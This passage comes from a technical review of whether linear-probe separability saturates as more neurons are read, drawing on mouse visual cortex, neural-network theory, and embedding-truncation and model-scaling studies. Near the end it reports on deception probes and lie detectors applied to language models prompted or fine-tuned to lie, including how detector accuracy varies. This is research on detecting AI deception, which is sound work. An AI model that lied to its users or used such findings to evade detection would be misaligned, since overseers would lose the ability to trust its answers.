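| Kafashan and colleagues | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Moosavi and colleagues | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Independent neurons | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The curve with the lowest saturation point and the curve with no ceiling predict almost the same growth up to 2,000 neurons. They differ clearly only above 2,000 neurons, where the first group had almost no data. The comparison is rough because the stimuli differed and the power law may not hold in small populations, but it shows why both groups could fit their recordings well.

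The conclusion that there is no ceiling is also an extrapolation. The recordings contained around 20,000 neurons, but Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 because they had too few trials for larger subsets. In simulations, their method usually identified correctly whether information was limited. But when γ was large, the estimates could drift toward the boundary between limited and unlimited information, and the researchers advise caution there. The γ values for the mice are some distance from that boundary.

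A high ceiling could also be present without visibly disturbing the power laws. If the ceiling were ten times the information that 2,500 neurons would carry without it, then by the formula for differential correlations it would reduce their information by only 9%. If information without the ceiling grew as N to the power 0.517, the population would need about 215,000 neurons to reach half the ceiling, which is not far below the lowest estimate of the number of neurons in the whole of V1.

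Moosavi and colleagues accept that the limited information in the retina must eventually stop information in V1 from growing, and say that their theory leaves out both this limit and the finite number of neurons there. They dispute that noise correlations among the neurons stop the growth first. For a brain area of fixed size, the practical question is therefore whether information is still rising appreciably at a few hundred thousand neurons. The evidence now favours continued growth well beyond 1,000 neurons, at least for fine differences in orientation, but there is much less evidence about the last tenfold increase.

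Answering the question would take more trials as well as more neurons. Kafashan and colleagues estimate that measuring the correlations precisely takes about as many trials per stimulus as there are neurons. For 20,000 neurons and two stimuli, that is 40,000 trials. At about 1.4 seconds per trial, the pace of the 43-to-47-degree experiment, the mouse would have to watch gratings for nearly 16 hours.

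## Theory: what a wider artificial network adds

In the brain, an extra neuron usually helps a readout at least a little by averaging out private noise. Artificial neurons usually have no private noise, so an extra one improves a linear readout only if its output isn't already a weighted sum of the existing neurons' outputs.

### Redundant neurons and new functions

Suppose k underlying variables determine a layer's activations, and each activation is a weighted sum of them. Any k neurons with linearly independent weights then determine all k variables, and every further neuron is a weighted sum of those k neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.8, where only the first responds to the concept, d′² was 2.78. If a third neuron's activation is the sum of the first two, those two fully determine its noise and its shift, so d′² stays at 2.78 no matter how many such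 neurons are added.

The curve can also reach this limit abruptly, rather than gradually as in the saturating formula. If the k variables have independent noise of equal variance and each neuron weights them at random, n neurons capture on average n/k of the full separability, so d′² rises in a straight line up to k neurons and then stays flat. In a real layer, the variables differ in variance, and there may be more of them than neurons, in which case the curve never reaches its flat part.

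A nonlinear neuron computes a new function of the same variables, which can raise linear separability. Suppose the input is a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 3 with it. Both classes have the same mean, so no number of linear neurons can detect the concept. A ReLU neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and its average output rises from 0.40 to 1.20 when the concept is present. A second ReLU neuron that takes −x as input separates the classes no better by itself, but the two outputs add up to |x|, which separates them much better. The table uses the average of the two classes' covariances.

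| Neurons | d′² |
|---|---|
| Any number of linear neurons | 0 |
| One ReLU neuron | 0.37 |
| Two ReLU neurons, reading x and −x | 1.40 |
| Unlimited ReLU neurons with different thresholds | 1.79 |

With enough thresholds, a readout can approximate any reasonable function of x, but d′² still levels off at 1.79 because a value such as 1.5 is almost equally likely in either class.

### Three sources of noise along the concept direction

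The limit of 1.79 exists because the input doesn't settle the label. One can calculate this limit for any two equally common classes. Let q be the probability that the concept is present given the input, and let V be the average of (2q − 1)² over all inputs. With labels of 1 and −1, V is the largest share of the label variance that any function of the input can explain. A readout with separability d′² explains a share of (d′²/4)/(1 + d′²/4), so

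d′² ≤ 4V/(1 − V).

In the example, V is 0.309. If annotators flip a random 10% of otherwise clear labels, V is 0.64 and the limit is 7.1, even for a network that recognises the concept perfectly. A wider layer can't raise this limit, because all its neurons respond to the same ambiguous or mislabelled examples. This limit is the closest parallel to the limited information that the cortex receives from the eye.

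A network can also make an error of its own and copy it to many neurons. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) analyse a two-layer linear network that learns to predict a number from noisy training examples. When training starts from small weights, every hidden neuron ends up as a multiple of one learned estimate, so reading 100 hidden neurons is no better than reading one. Let S be the variance of the true weights divided by that of the training noise, and let α be the number of training examples per input dimension. For α above 1, their results imply that the hidden layer can explain a share

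S/(S + 1/(α − 1))

of the variance in the true target. If S is 1, that is 50% with two examples per dimension and 91% with eleven. The formula doesn't contain the layer's width, so more training data would raise this ceiling but more neurons would not. The input itself still determines the target exactly, and a probe fitted there on enough clean labels would have no such limit.

A similar distinction appears in networks whose neurons feed back to one another. In the model in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018), input noise makes the readout fluctuate by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. In a large network, only these fluctuations remain significant.

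Finally, other features can vary along the concept direction. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and some feature directions must then overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in one dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the activation is f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of f₁, whatever the value of p, and copying the activation to more neurons would not improve it. Applying a ReLU to the activation explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 89% when p is 0.1, because it fails only when both features are present.

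When many features share many dimensions, the interference between them shrinks as the layer widens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the typical overlap between two feature directions in m dimensions at about 1/√m. If k features are active at once, each with a value of 1, their interference has a variance of about k/m, so d′² is about m/k and grows in proportion to the width, as it does with private noise.

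Shi and colleagues also derive the minimum error of a linear readout, which gives nearly the same answer. Suppose 100,000 independent features share 3,584 dimensions evenly, and each is present in one input out of a thousand. The best linear readout explains only 3.6% of a feature's variance, but it still separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, with a d′² of about 37. This is because a rare feature has very little variance compared with the jump when it appears. This kind of interference creates a ceiling only if the number of active features grows along with the width.

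*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that one fixed linear readout must recover every feature with a small error on every input with at most k active features. It proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, this takes a width m of about k², compared with about k for a nonlinear decoder. The requirement covers the worst case, where k overlaps of 1/√m all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. With random signs, the overlaps partly cancel, and their typical total is only √(k/m).

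Another feature imposes a ceiling only if its direction stays parallel to δ as the layer widens. Suppose a second feature is present in half of all inputs, independently of the concept, and shifts every neuron half as far as the concept does. In units of the squared gap, it adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 along δ, so the ceiling is 1/0.0625 = 16. If the second feature's direction differs from δ, a readout may be able to subtract the feature. Garg and colleagues make the related point that a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, but those directions need not be perpendicular to each other.

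According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference from overlapping features acts like noise when the features are sparse and weakly correlated, but a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference reinforces the signal.

### Why a later layer can be easier to read

As in the brain, a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the one before it, but that information can be easier to read linearly. In the ReLU example, x has a d′² of 0 and |x| has a d′² of 1.40, even though |x| loses the sign of x. Garg and colleagues cite experiments by Alain and Bengio (2016) on vision networks, in which linear classifiers detected features such as the presence of a cat increasingly well in deeper layers.

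Nonlinear steps can also remove interference. In another example from Shi and colleagues, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only one feature is active, reading along either of the other two directions gives minus half its value. A ReLU sets these negative values to zero and leaves the active feature unchanged. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel to zero, as if none were active, so no later layer can recover them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that any network that computes with overlapping features must correct interference, and must therefore treat feature directions differently from other directions.

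A ceiling measured at one layer may therefore disappear at the next if it came from interference that a nonlinear step can remove, but a ceiling caused by ambiguous inputs applies to every layer.

### Networks of unlimited width

A network's behaviour as its width grows without limit depends on how its initial weights and learning rates change with width. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) explains that under the standard scaling, hidden features stay essentially as they were at random initialisation. Each added neuron then computes a random function of the input.

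A readout of random neurons can need a very large number of them to predict well. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find that, given enough training data, the best achievable network of 75 hidden neurons predicts the target better than a readout of 33,750 random neurons. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that reproducing even a single target neuron can take exponentially many random ones, or exponentially large weights. A readout of random neurons might therefore seem to have stopped improving when it is only improving very slowly.

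Other scalings, such as the maximal update parameterisation (µP), let hidden features change during training at any width. Theory predicts that the neurons in a very wide layer then behave like independent draws from one fixed distribution. The similarity of two inputs, defined as the product of their activations averaged over neurons, therefore behaves like an average of independent draws and converges as neurons are added.

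A ridge probe depends on the activations only through these similarities. Leaving out the constant, its output for a new input is

kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K contains the similarities among the labelled examples, k now contains their similarities to the new input, and y contains the labels. Once the similarities stop changing with width, so do the probe's predictions. This assumes a fixed set of labelled examples and a fixed λ relative to the averaged similarities.

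The resulting plateau may not reflect a limit on the information in the layer. Without private noise, the variance of each noise component grows in proportion to the width, so each component contributes a fixed amount to d′². The optimal readout's d′² is bounded only if these contributions have a finite sum. The ridge probe levels off whether or not the sum is finite, because λ suppresses the components with the least variance.

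*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves that one kind of network has a finite number of distinct neurons even at infinite width. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence by noisy gradient descent with weight decay, which penalises large weights. As the width grows to infinity and the training noise vanishes, the neurons' input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups.

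Neurons that share a direction are multiples of each other, so a linear readout stops improving once it has one neuron from each direction. However, the bound on the number of directions is often too large to be useful. Ten training points in a plane allow at most 91 directions, but a thousand points allow up to almost a million.

### Whether wider networks learn the same features

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how wide µP networks must be to approach their infinite-width behaviour. Sufficiently wide networks agreed in their losses, their predictions for individual inputs and their similarity matrices. A width of 128 was enough for CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, while ImageNet required about 512 and the text dataset Wikitext-103 about 4,000.

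Where this agreement holds, training a wider network is much like drawing more neurons from the same population. The theory of random subsampling would then apply approximately to separately trained networks, which it otherwise doesn't cover.

On harder tasks, the agreement breaks down as training continues. Narrower networks fall behind, and averaging the outputs of several doesn't match one wide network. Vyas and colleagues found that the losses late in training follow power laws that approach a limit as width grows. But they warn that they held training time fixed, while developers often train larger models on more data. A plateau in µP networks at a fixed training time is therefore weak evidence about successive generations of language models.

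Wide networks may learn similar hidden layers even when their training labels are noisy. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of increasing width, each from several random initialisations. In the widest networks, inputs close together in one network's hidden layer were also close together in another's, at every level of label noise tested. The networks' outputs agreed this well only when the labels were clean. When noisy labels make a network's output unreliable, a probe fitted to its hidden layer with clean labels might therefore do better than that output.

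More recent work suggests that larger networks also acquire features that smaller ones lack. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons in separately trained models that are each other's closest match across the same inputs. They compared language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would therefore have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, but they would make up a smaller share of its neurons. Rosetta neurons also became more specialised as models grew, for example in code or mathematics.

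This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger model draws more neurons from a fixed distribution. The unmatched neurons may still encode the same information, because two networks can mix the same features differently across their neurons, and a linear readout could recover those features from either network.

### How correlated variability affects classification capacity

Another line of theory concerns how many classes a layer can separate per dimension. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) treat the activations for each class, such as all pictures of birds, as a cloud with a centre and a spread along several axes. They assign P classes at random to two groups and ask whether a linear readout can classify every point in every cloud correctly. The capacity is the largest ratio of P to the number of dimensions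 N at which this almost always succeeds when P and N are both very large. If each cloud is a single point and no safety margin is required, their formula gives a capacity of 2, so 1,000 dimensions can separate up to about 2,000 points.

For spherical clouds of radius r whose centres have a typical length of r₀, capacity without a margin depends only on the number of axes and the ratio

r√(1 − a) / (r₀√(1 − c)),

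where a is the correlation between the axes of different clouds and c is the correlation between their centres. A larger ratio means a lower capacity. If c is 0.75, capacity falls as much as if every cloud had doubled in radius. If a is also 0.75, the two effects cancel exactly.

As a approaches 1, all the clouds vary along the same few directions. A readout can avoid those directions, so the clouds become as easy to separate as single points. The sphere model draws the axes independently of the centres, and in a high-dimensional space such random axes are nearly perpendicular to the differences between centres. The model therefore rules out differential correlations by assumption, so this result doesn't contradict the theory of information-limiting correlations.

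As c approaches 1, the differences between the centres vanish and the capacity falls to zero. For any smaller c, a wide enough layer can separate a given number of classes if the added dimensions are independent and the clouds keep their shape. The theory therefore implies a limit on the number of classes at a fixed width, but not on the separability of one concept as width grows.

Wakhloo and colleagues tested their general formula, which allows any pattern of correlations, on ImageNet activations from a ResNet50 trained without labels. The formula accurately predicted the simulated capacity, while an earlier approximation greatly overestimated it in later layers. Grouping the classes at random makes this a demanding test, since a natural concept such as "animal" is probably easier to separate than an arbitrary half of the classes.

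*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) extends the theory to continuous variables, such as an object's size and position. It defines the critical dimension as the smallest number of random dimensions in which, at least half the time, some linear readout fits the values to within a chosen error. For both size and position, the critical dimension was lower in a macaque's V4 than in the raw image pixels, and lower still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. This supports the idea that later stages are easier to read linearly. However, each calculation used only 75 responses, and 75 linearly independent neurons can fit any 75 values exactly. The critical dimension therefore measures how easily a readout can fit the given responses, but not its accuracy on new ones.

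## Experiments: removing dimensions from a trained network

In theory, a wide layer can contain many neurons that add nothing to a linear readout. Researchers can check this by keeping a trained network fixed, deleting part of a layer's output and fitting a new probe to the rest. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023). The last hidden layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons, and a probe on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Different random picks gave nearly the same accuracy, so the useful information is spread across many neurons.

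They also measured what fraction of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Multiplying the remaining fraction by the layer's width gives the approximate number of neurons each task needs. The two tasks on the right have about a hundred classes each.

| Network | Width | CIFAR10 | Pets | CIFAR100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
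| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

CIFAR10 needs 100 to 200 neurons in all of these networks, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. These counts are rough because the researchers tried only a few subset sizes. Tasks with more classes need more neurons, probably in part because a linear readout can use up to nine directions to separate ten classes and up to 101 to separate 102.

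When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with a narrower final layer, the redundancy decreased. With only eight neurons in that layer, the probe needed more than 90% of them. Penalising correlations between neurons during training had little effect on the redundancy. Neurons can be redundant without being strongly correlated. For example, if 2,048 neurons each mix the same 100 independent variables at random, the correlation between any two is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, yet almost any 100 of them determine all the rest.

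Dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes. A subset of neurons that keeps 90% of the average accuracy may therefore be nearly useless for one concept.

### Half of a text embedding

A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding, which is used to classify or search text. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the dimensions in embeddings from six encoders and tested the shortened embeddings on 26 tasks. In classification, every encoder kept between 95% and 98% of its original score. In retrieval (finding the documents relevant to a query), five kept about 95% or more. The sixth, Contriever, kept only 87%, a larger loss than the paper's headline figure of less than 10%.

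Removing dimensions may do little harm because encoders use their space poorly, for example by crowding all texts into a narrow cone or by duplicating dimensions. To test this, Takeshita and colleagues trained two language models, one of them T5, as encoders and saved copies during training. T5's embeddings spread out as training went on, and their dimensions became less correlated, but the halved embeddings stayed at 98% to 102% of the full score throughout. The correlations between this percentage and three measures of how well the model used its space were 0.36, −0.47 and 0.45, which the researchers considered too weak to support the explanation. All three have the sign the explanation predicts, though, and the percentage hardly varied, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The test makes a strong effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

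The researchers' explanation is that many dimensions lower performance. If so, random deletion would discard harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. They removed one dimension at a time from the encoder E5-large, and 430 of the 1,024 removals raised the average classification score. But the effects are tiny, with nearly all the scores between 0.7140 and 0.7146. Removing a useless dimension would also raise the score about half the time by chance.

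The overlap between datasets isn't decisive either. In the encoder MPNet, more than 20% of dimensions lowered performance on five of 13 retrieval datasets. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of lowering performance on each dataset, about 22% would lower it on exactly five. The best evidence is that deleting only the harmful dimensions raised the retrieval score of one encoder, Sentence-T5, while deleting only the helpful ones made it drop quickly. But the researchers had chosen the dimensions by their effect on the same kind of score, which made this result more likely.

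The rule that d′² can't fall as neurons are added assumes optimal weights, so dimensions can still be harmful when the weights aren't optimal. Retrieval usually ranks documents by cosine similarity, which has no fitted weights and so can't give a harmful dimension less weight. Classifiers do have fitted weights, but these are fitted on a limited number of examples and may not be optimal.

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the last hidden vector in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, just before the step that predicts the next token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both models' accuracy fell from about 76% to below 5%. Small errors add up over a long answer. If a model has a 97% chance of choosing each token acceptably, it has only about a 5% chance of completing a 100-token answer without a mistake. The experiment also didn't refit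 the output weights, so it doesn't show that the remaining dimensions lacked the necessary information.

The reading test SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence against this, even though the models kept 97% and nearly 100% of their scores. The full models scored only 51.87% and 50.12%, barely above the 50.07% that a model would get by declaring every question unanswerable. Every truncated run scored exactly 50.07%.

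### From thousands of dimensions to two

Some newer encoders accept an instruction describing the task along with the text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened these encoders' embeddings by keeping only the first few dimensions. Keeping randomly chosen dimensions gave similar results. With two of its 3,584 dimensions, the encoder gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.34 on classification, slightly above E5-large's 75.69 with all 1,024 dimensions. In clustering, which groups texts by topic without labels, cutting gte-Qwen2 to 128 dimensions lowered its score by about 0.8 points, while the same cut lowered E5-large's score by about 13.

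The instruction may explain much of this. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring embeddings vary. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 11 with clustering instructions, 22 with classification instructions and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or comparing sentences. An encoder instructed to judge sentiment can apparently discard much of the text's other meaning and spread the sentiment over many dimensions.

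Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, projected embeddings onto their leading principal components and then went further by storing each number with fewer bits. For gte-Qwen2, 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text, was enough to keep 99.5% of the classification score. Four of the five classification tasks have only two possible labels, such as toxic or not toxic, which one bit can store. The result still shows that the encoder's leading components contain the answer, since the researchers chose those components without using labels.

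Developers sometimes use Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) to make encoders survive truncation, by training the first 64, 128 or 256 dimensions to work on their own. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used MRL. The encoders trained without it nearly always did better until about 80% of the dimensions had been removed, so ordinary training already produces most of the redundancy.

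### Why retrieval needs more dimensions

Compression lowers retrieval scores much more. With about 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 5.9% of its retrieval score. It kept 52.1% with ten times as much storage and 96.0% with a hundred times as much.

A classifier separates classes chosen in advance, and for two classes the optimal readout is a single direction. A retrieval system has to rank documents for any query, so each embedding must preserve many distinctions at once. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of documents that no query can return as its top results.

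Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, saw this difference within a single encoder, the 384-dimensional MiniLM. After they reduced its embeddings to 32 principal components, sentences from film reviews kept fewer than four of their ten nearest neighbours on average, but truncation changed at most about 7% of a sentiment probe's positive or negative decisions. When they used the same encoder to search scientific abstracts, its ranking score (from 0 to 1) fell by 0.034 at 128 dimensions and by 0.192 at 32. The loss at 32 dimensions was larger for queries with few close neighbours.

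A curve that flattens for one concept therefore tells us little about how many dimensions another concept needs, even in the same layer.

### Directions that CLIP can do without

*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) removes the directions in which embeddings vary least. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. In a 768-dimensional version, removing 164 low-variance directions lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet only from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3%. In SigLIP2, a related model, removing 405 of the 1,024 directions, again those with low variance, lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.4%.

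The noise that limits a linear readout lies along δ and has a large variance, whereas the paper uses "noise" for these low-variance directions. Such directions can hold most of the separability, as in the earlier two-neuron example. CLIP's comparison with class names makes little use of them because, unlike an optimal readout, it doesn't divide by the variance. Grzywaczewski and colleagues show that CLIP's classification method doesn't need these directions, but a probe fitted to labelled images might still use them.

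The directions in which text embeddings vary most are not always the most useful for retrieval. Contriever kept 77.3% of its retrieval score when its embeddings were halved by keeping the leading principal components, and 87.3% when half of the dimensions were deleted at random. Principal components worked better than random deletion for most of the other encoders in the study.

### Redundancy is not a ceiling

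A layer is redundant if part of it can do what the whole layer does, whereas a ceiling limits how much adding more neurons of the same kind can improve the readout. A sample of only 100 neurons from the earlier population, whose d′² has a ceiling of 4, would show little redundancy, because removing half of them would lower d′² from 2.0 to 1.33.

In a two-class task, a layer with no redundancy can lose less than 10% of its accuracy when half its dimensions are deleted, so a small loss doesn't establish redundancy. Suppose every dimension contributes equally and independently, so that none is redundant and there is no ceiling. Deleting half of them halves d′². By the Gaussian formula for two equally common classes, accuracy then falls by at most 9.7% of its original value, with the worst case being a drop from 84.1% to 76.0%.

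The six text encoders, whose average classification scores were between 62% and 71%, lost 2% to 5%. At those scores, a two-class task without redundancy would lose about 6% to 8%. The smaller loss suggests some real redundancy, although the comparison is rough because many of the tasks have more than two classes. Staying accurate with only 20% of a layer isn't conclusive evidence of redundancy either, because independent neurons with a starting d′² of 64 would still be 96.3% accurate after losing 80% of them.

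The more extreme results are much stronger evidence. gte-Qwen2 lost very little classification performance when only eight of its 3,584 dimensions were kept. If the dimensions were independent, even a d′² of 64 would fall to 0.14, and accuracy would drop to 57%.

This redundancy could have several explanations. All neurons may share variability along δ, as in the neuroscience theory. The layer may contain only a few variables relevant to the task, which can be recovered from a handful of dimensions. The task may also be so easy that accuracy is already near its maximum while separability keeps growing. All three can produce the same flat accuracy curve, and these truncation studies report accuracy or ranking scores, without d′² or a shuffled control.

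In at least some cases, a readout seems likely to stop improving because only a few variables are relevant to the concept. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined how three language models represent arithmetic concepts, such as the last digit of an answer. Its probes used subspaces with a median of nine dimensions and a maximum of 199, and the subspaces for different concepts overlapped heavily. The activations also contained plenty of structure outside these subspaces, so a layer can represent much else even when only a few of its dimensions are relevant to a given concept.

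*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a comparison that can't really support it. On 400 examples of reasoning and factual recall, a one-dimensional projection matched the accuracy of a 1,024-dimensional probe to four decimal places. The paper takes this as evidence that the information isn't spread over several directions. But a two-class linear probe always reduces the activations to one number, however many dimensions it reads. The match shows that a simple way of choosing the direction worked as well as fitting 1,024 weights, and fitting that many weights is difficult with only 400 examples.

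### The closest tests on language models

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a neuroscientist's subsampling. They trained probes on six language models to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then pooled the neurons from all layers of each model and trained probes on random subsets of 0.01% to 0.5% of them, averaging the results over 30 draws. For comparison, they used sparse regression to select the same number of neurons.

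Even 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, worked well on a separate test using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Chosen neurons did better than random ones, and their advantage grew as the subsets shrank. Information about grammar is therefore spread widely, although some neurons carry much more of it than others.

An earlier experiment on the language model Llama2-7B supports the same conclusion. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the model's 352,256 feedforward neurons by how well they indicated a language skill and built probes from groups of 64. Accuracy fell only gradually from the highest-ranked groups to the lowest, and even the lowest groups beat the random baseline.

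Neither experiment can show whether there is a ceiling. Wang and colleagues tried four subset sizes, none larger than 0.5% of the neurons, and measured accuracy and AUROC. Their test sentences also contain different errors from the training sentences, so a probe's performance could level off because it has learned to detect shuffled words rather than because the neurons share noise. Still, their roughly 80,000 training sentences for about 500 neurons would be more than enough to estimate d′² with the bias correction described earlier.

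Researchers seldom calculate the full d′² for language models, mainly because it requires inverting Σ. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) instead divides the distance between the class averages by the overall spread, because the inverse is unstable in high-dimensional activations. It notes that two layers with the same score can differ in their true separability. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) proves that this difference can be very large for the vectors that language models use to represent numbers. Two sets of vectors with equally strong signals can differ in separability by a factor that depends on how unevenly the noise is spread over directions.

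Two papers are partial exceptions. *LLM Router* (2026) reduces the activations to their principal components, calculates separability, and uses it to choose which layer to probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures d′ along single directions, such as the mean difference. Neither value is the d′² of a whole layer, because the first leaves out the low-variance components and the second depends on the chosen direction.

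As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the neuroscientists' saturating curve to a probe on a language model. The closest in name is *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which defines the "saturation rank" of language-model embeddings as the number of dimensions needed to predict recorded brain activity almost as well as the full embedding does. This rank does not measure how well examples with and without a concept can be separated. Although the redundancy of language models' activations is well documented, whether shared variability limits how well concept probes can perform on them is therefore still untested.

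## Experiments: probes on models of different sizes

Deleting neurons from one trained model shows how much of a layer a probe needs, but many more studies fit the same probe to separate models of increasing size. Most find that larger models give better probes. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested deception probes on 12 language models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Its correlation with model size was 0.81, so size accounts for about two thirds of the variance in AUROC between models.

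When AUROC rises steadily, separability grows by a larger amount at each step and shows no sign of levelling off. By the Gaussian formula, AUROCs of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 correspond to d′² values of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8, an increase of about 40% each time.

How much size helps depends on the concept and the model family. Wu and Wei describe the trend as a power law. For their probe that reads all layers, the exponents ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 across 30 comparisons. If the exponent applies to the error (1 − AUROC), a tenfold larger model would have 9% less error with the lowest exponent and 77% less with the highest.

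Results from vision are mixed. Wu and Wei cite work by Zhai and colleagues in which the error of linear probes on ImageNet levelled off as computing power increased. The probes used only ten labelled images per class, so scarce or ambiguous labels could explain the plateau. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that linear probes on CLIP models kept improving with scale. Among models with the same training data, the improvement followed a straight line on logarithmic axes.

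### A new small model can beat an old large one

The UK AI Security Institute has run the widest comparison so far. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations, on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They prompted the models to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely. All four detectors did better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

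A larger model is not necessarily more capable, though. One of the activation probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Qwen3-4B, 0.74 on Qwen3-8B and 0.87 on Qwen3-14B, but only 0.74 on Qwen3-32B. It reached 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model an eighth the size of Qwen3-32B. Changes in training between generations can evidently matter more than an eightfold difference in size.

Some of the variation may come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it so that 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies, and a badly placed threshold lowers balanced accuracy even when the probe separates the two classes equally well. On models fine-tuned to lie, the same type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to guessing, but a median AUROC of 0.75. They also chose between two linear probes and a small neural network for each model, so the results don't all come from linear readouts.

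### Accuracy against hidden dimension

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted probe accuracy against model width, whereas most studies plot it against the number of parameters. They trained linear probes to tell prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, and tested them on emotions left out of training. Accuracy was clearly higher in models more than about 2,000 dimensions wide. They concluded that abstract concepts need a large enough activation space to be linearly represented.

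The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it mixes model families that differ in much more than width. The narrower models include GPT-XL and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the wider ones include Llama2-7B. Cho and colleagues' results also include a counterexample, a probe for correct answers that reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the smallest GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions.

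Teo and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, showing that a bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear functions grows as √(D/N) for D dimensions and N examples. Rademacher complexity measures how well these functions can fit random labels. But a probe that can fit random labels is more prone to overfitting, and the bound doesn't measure how clearly a model represents emotion.

The Pythia models make a cleaner comparison because they all trained on the same text. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed them for associations that a prompt set up between items. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended at or barely above chance, while those with a billion or more ended between 0.65 and 0.71. The 1-billion model is twice as wide as the 410-million one (2,048 dimensions against 1,024) but has fewer layers (16 against 24), so extra depth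 can't explain the jump. Width might, but the larger model also has more than twice as many parameters. Size made little difference beyond a billion parameters. However, the probes read a fixed middle layer, so they could have missed improvements in other layers.

### Some signals grow with size and others don't

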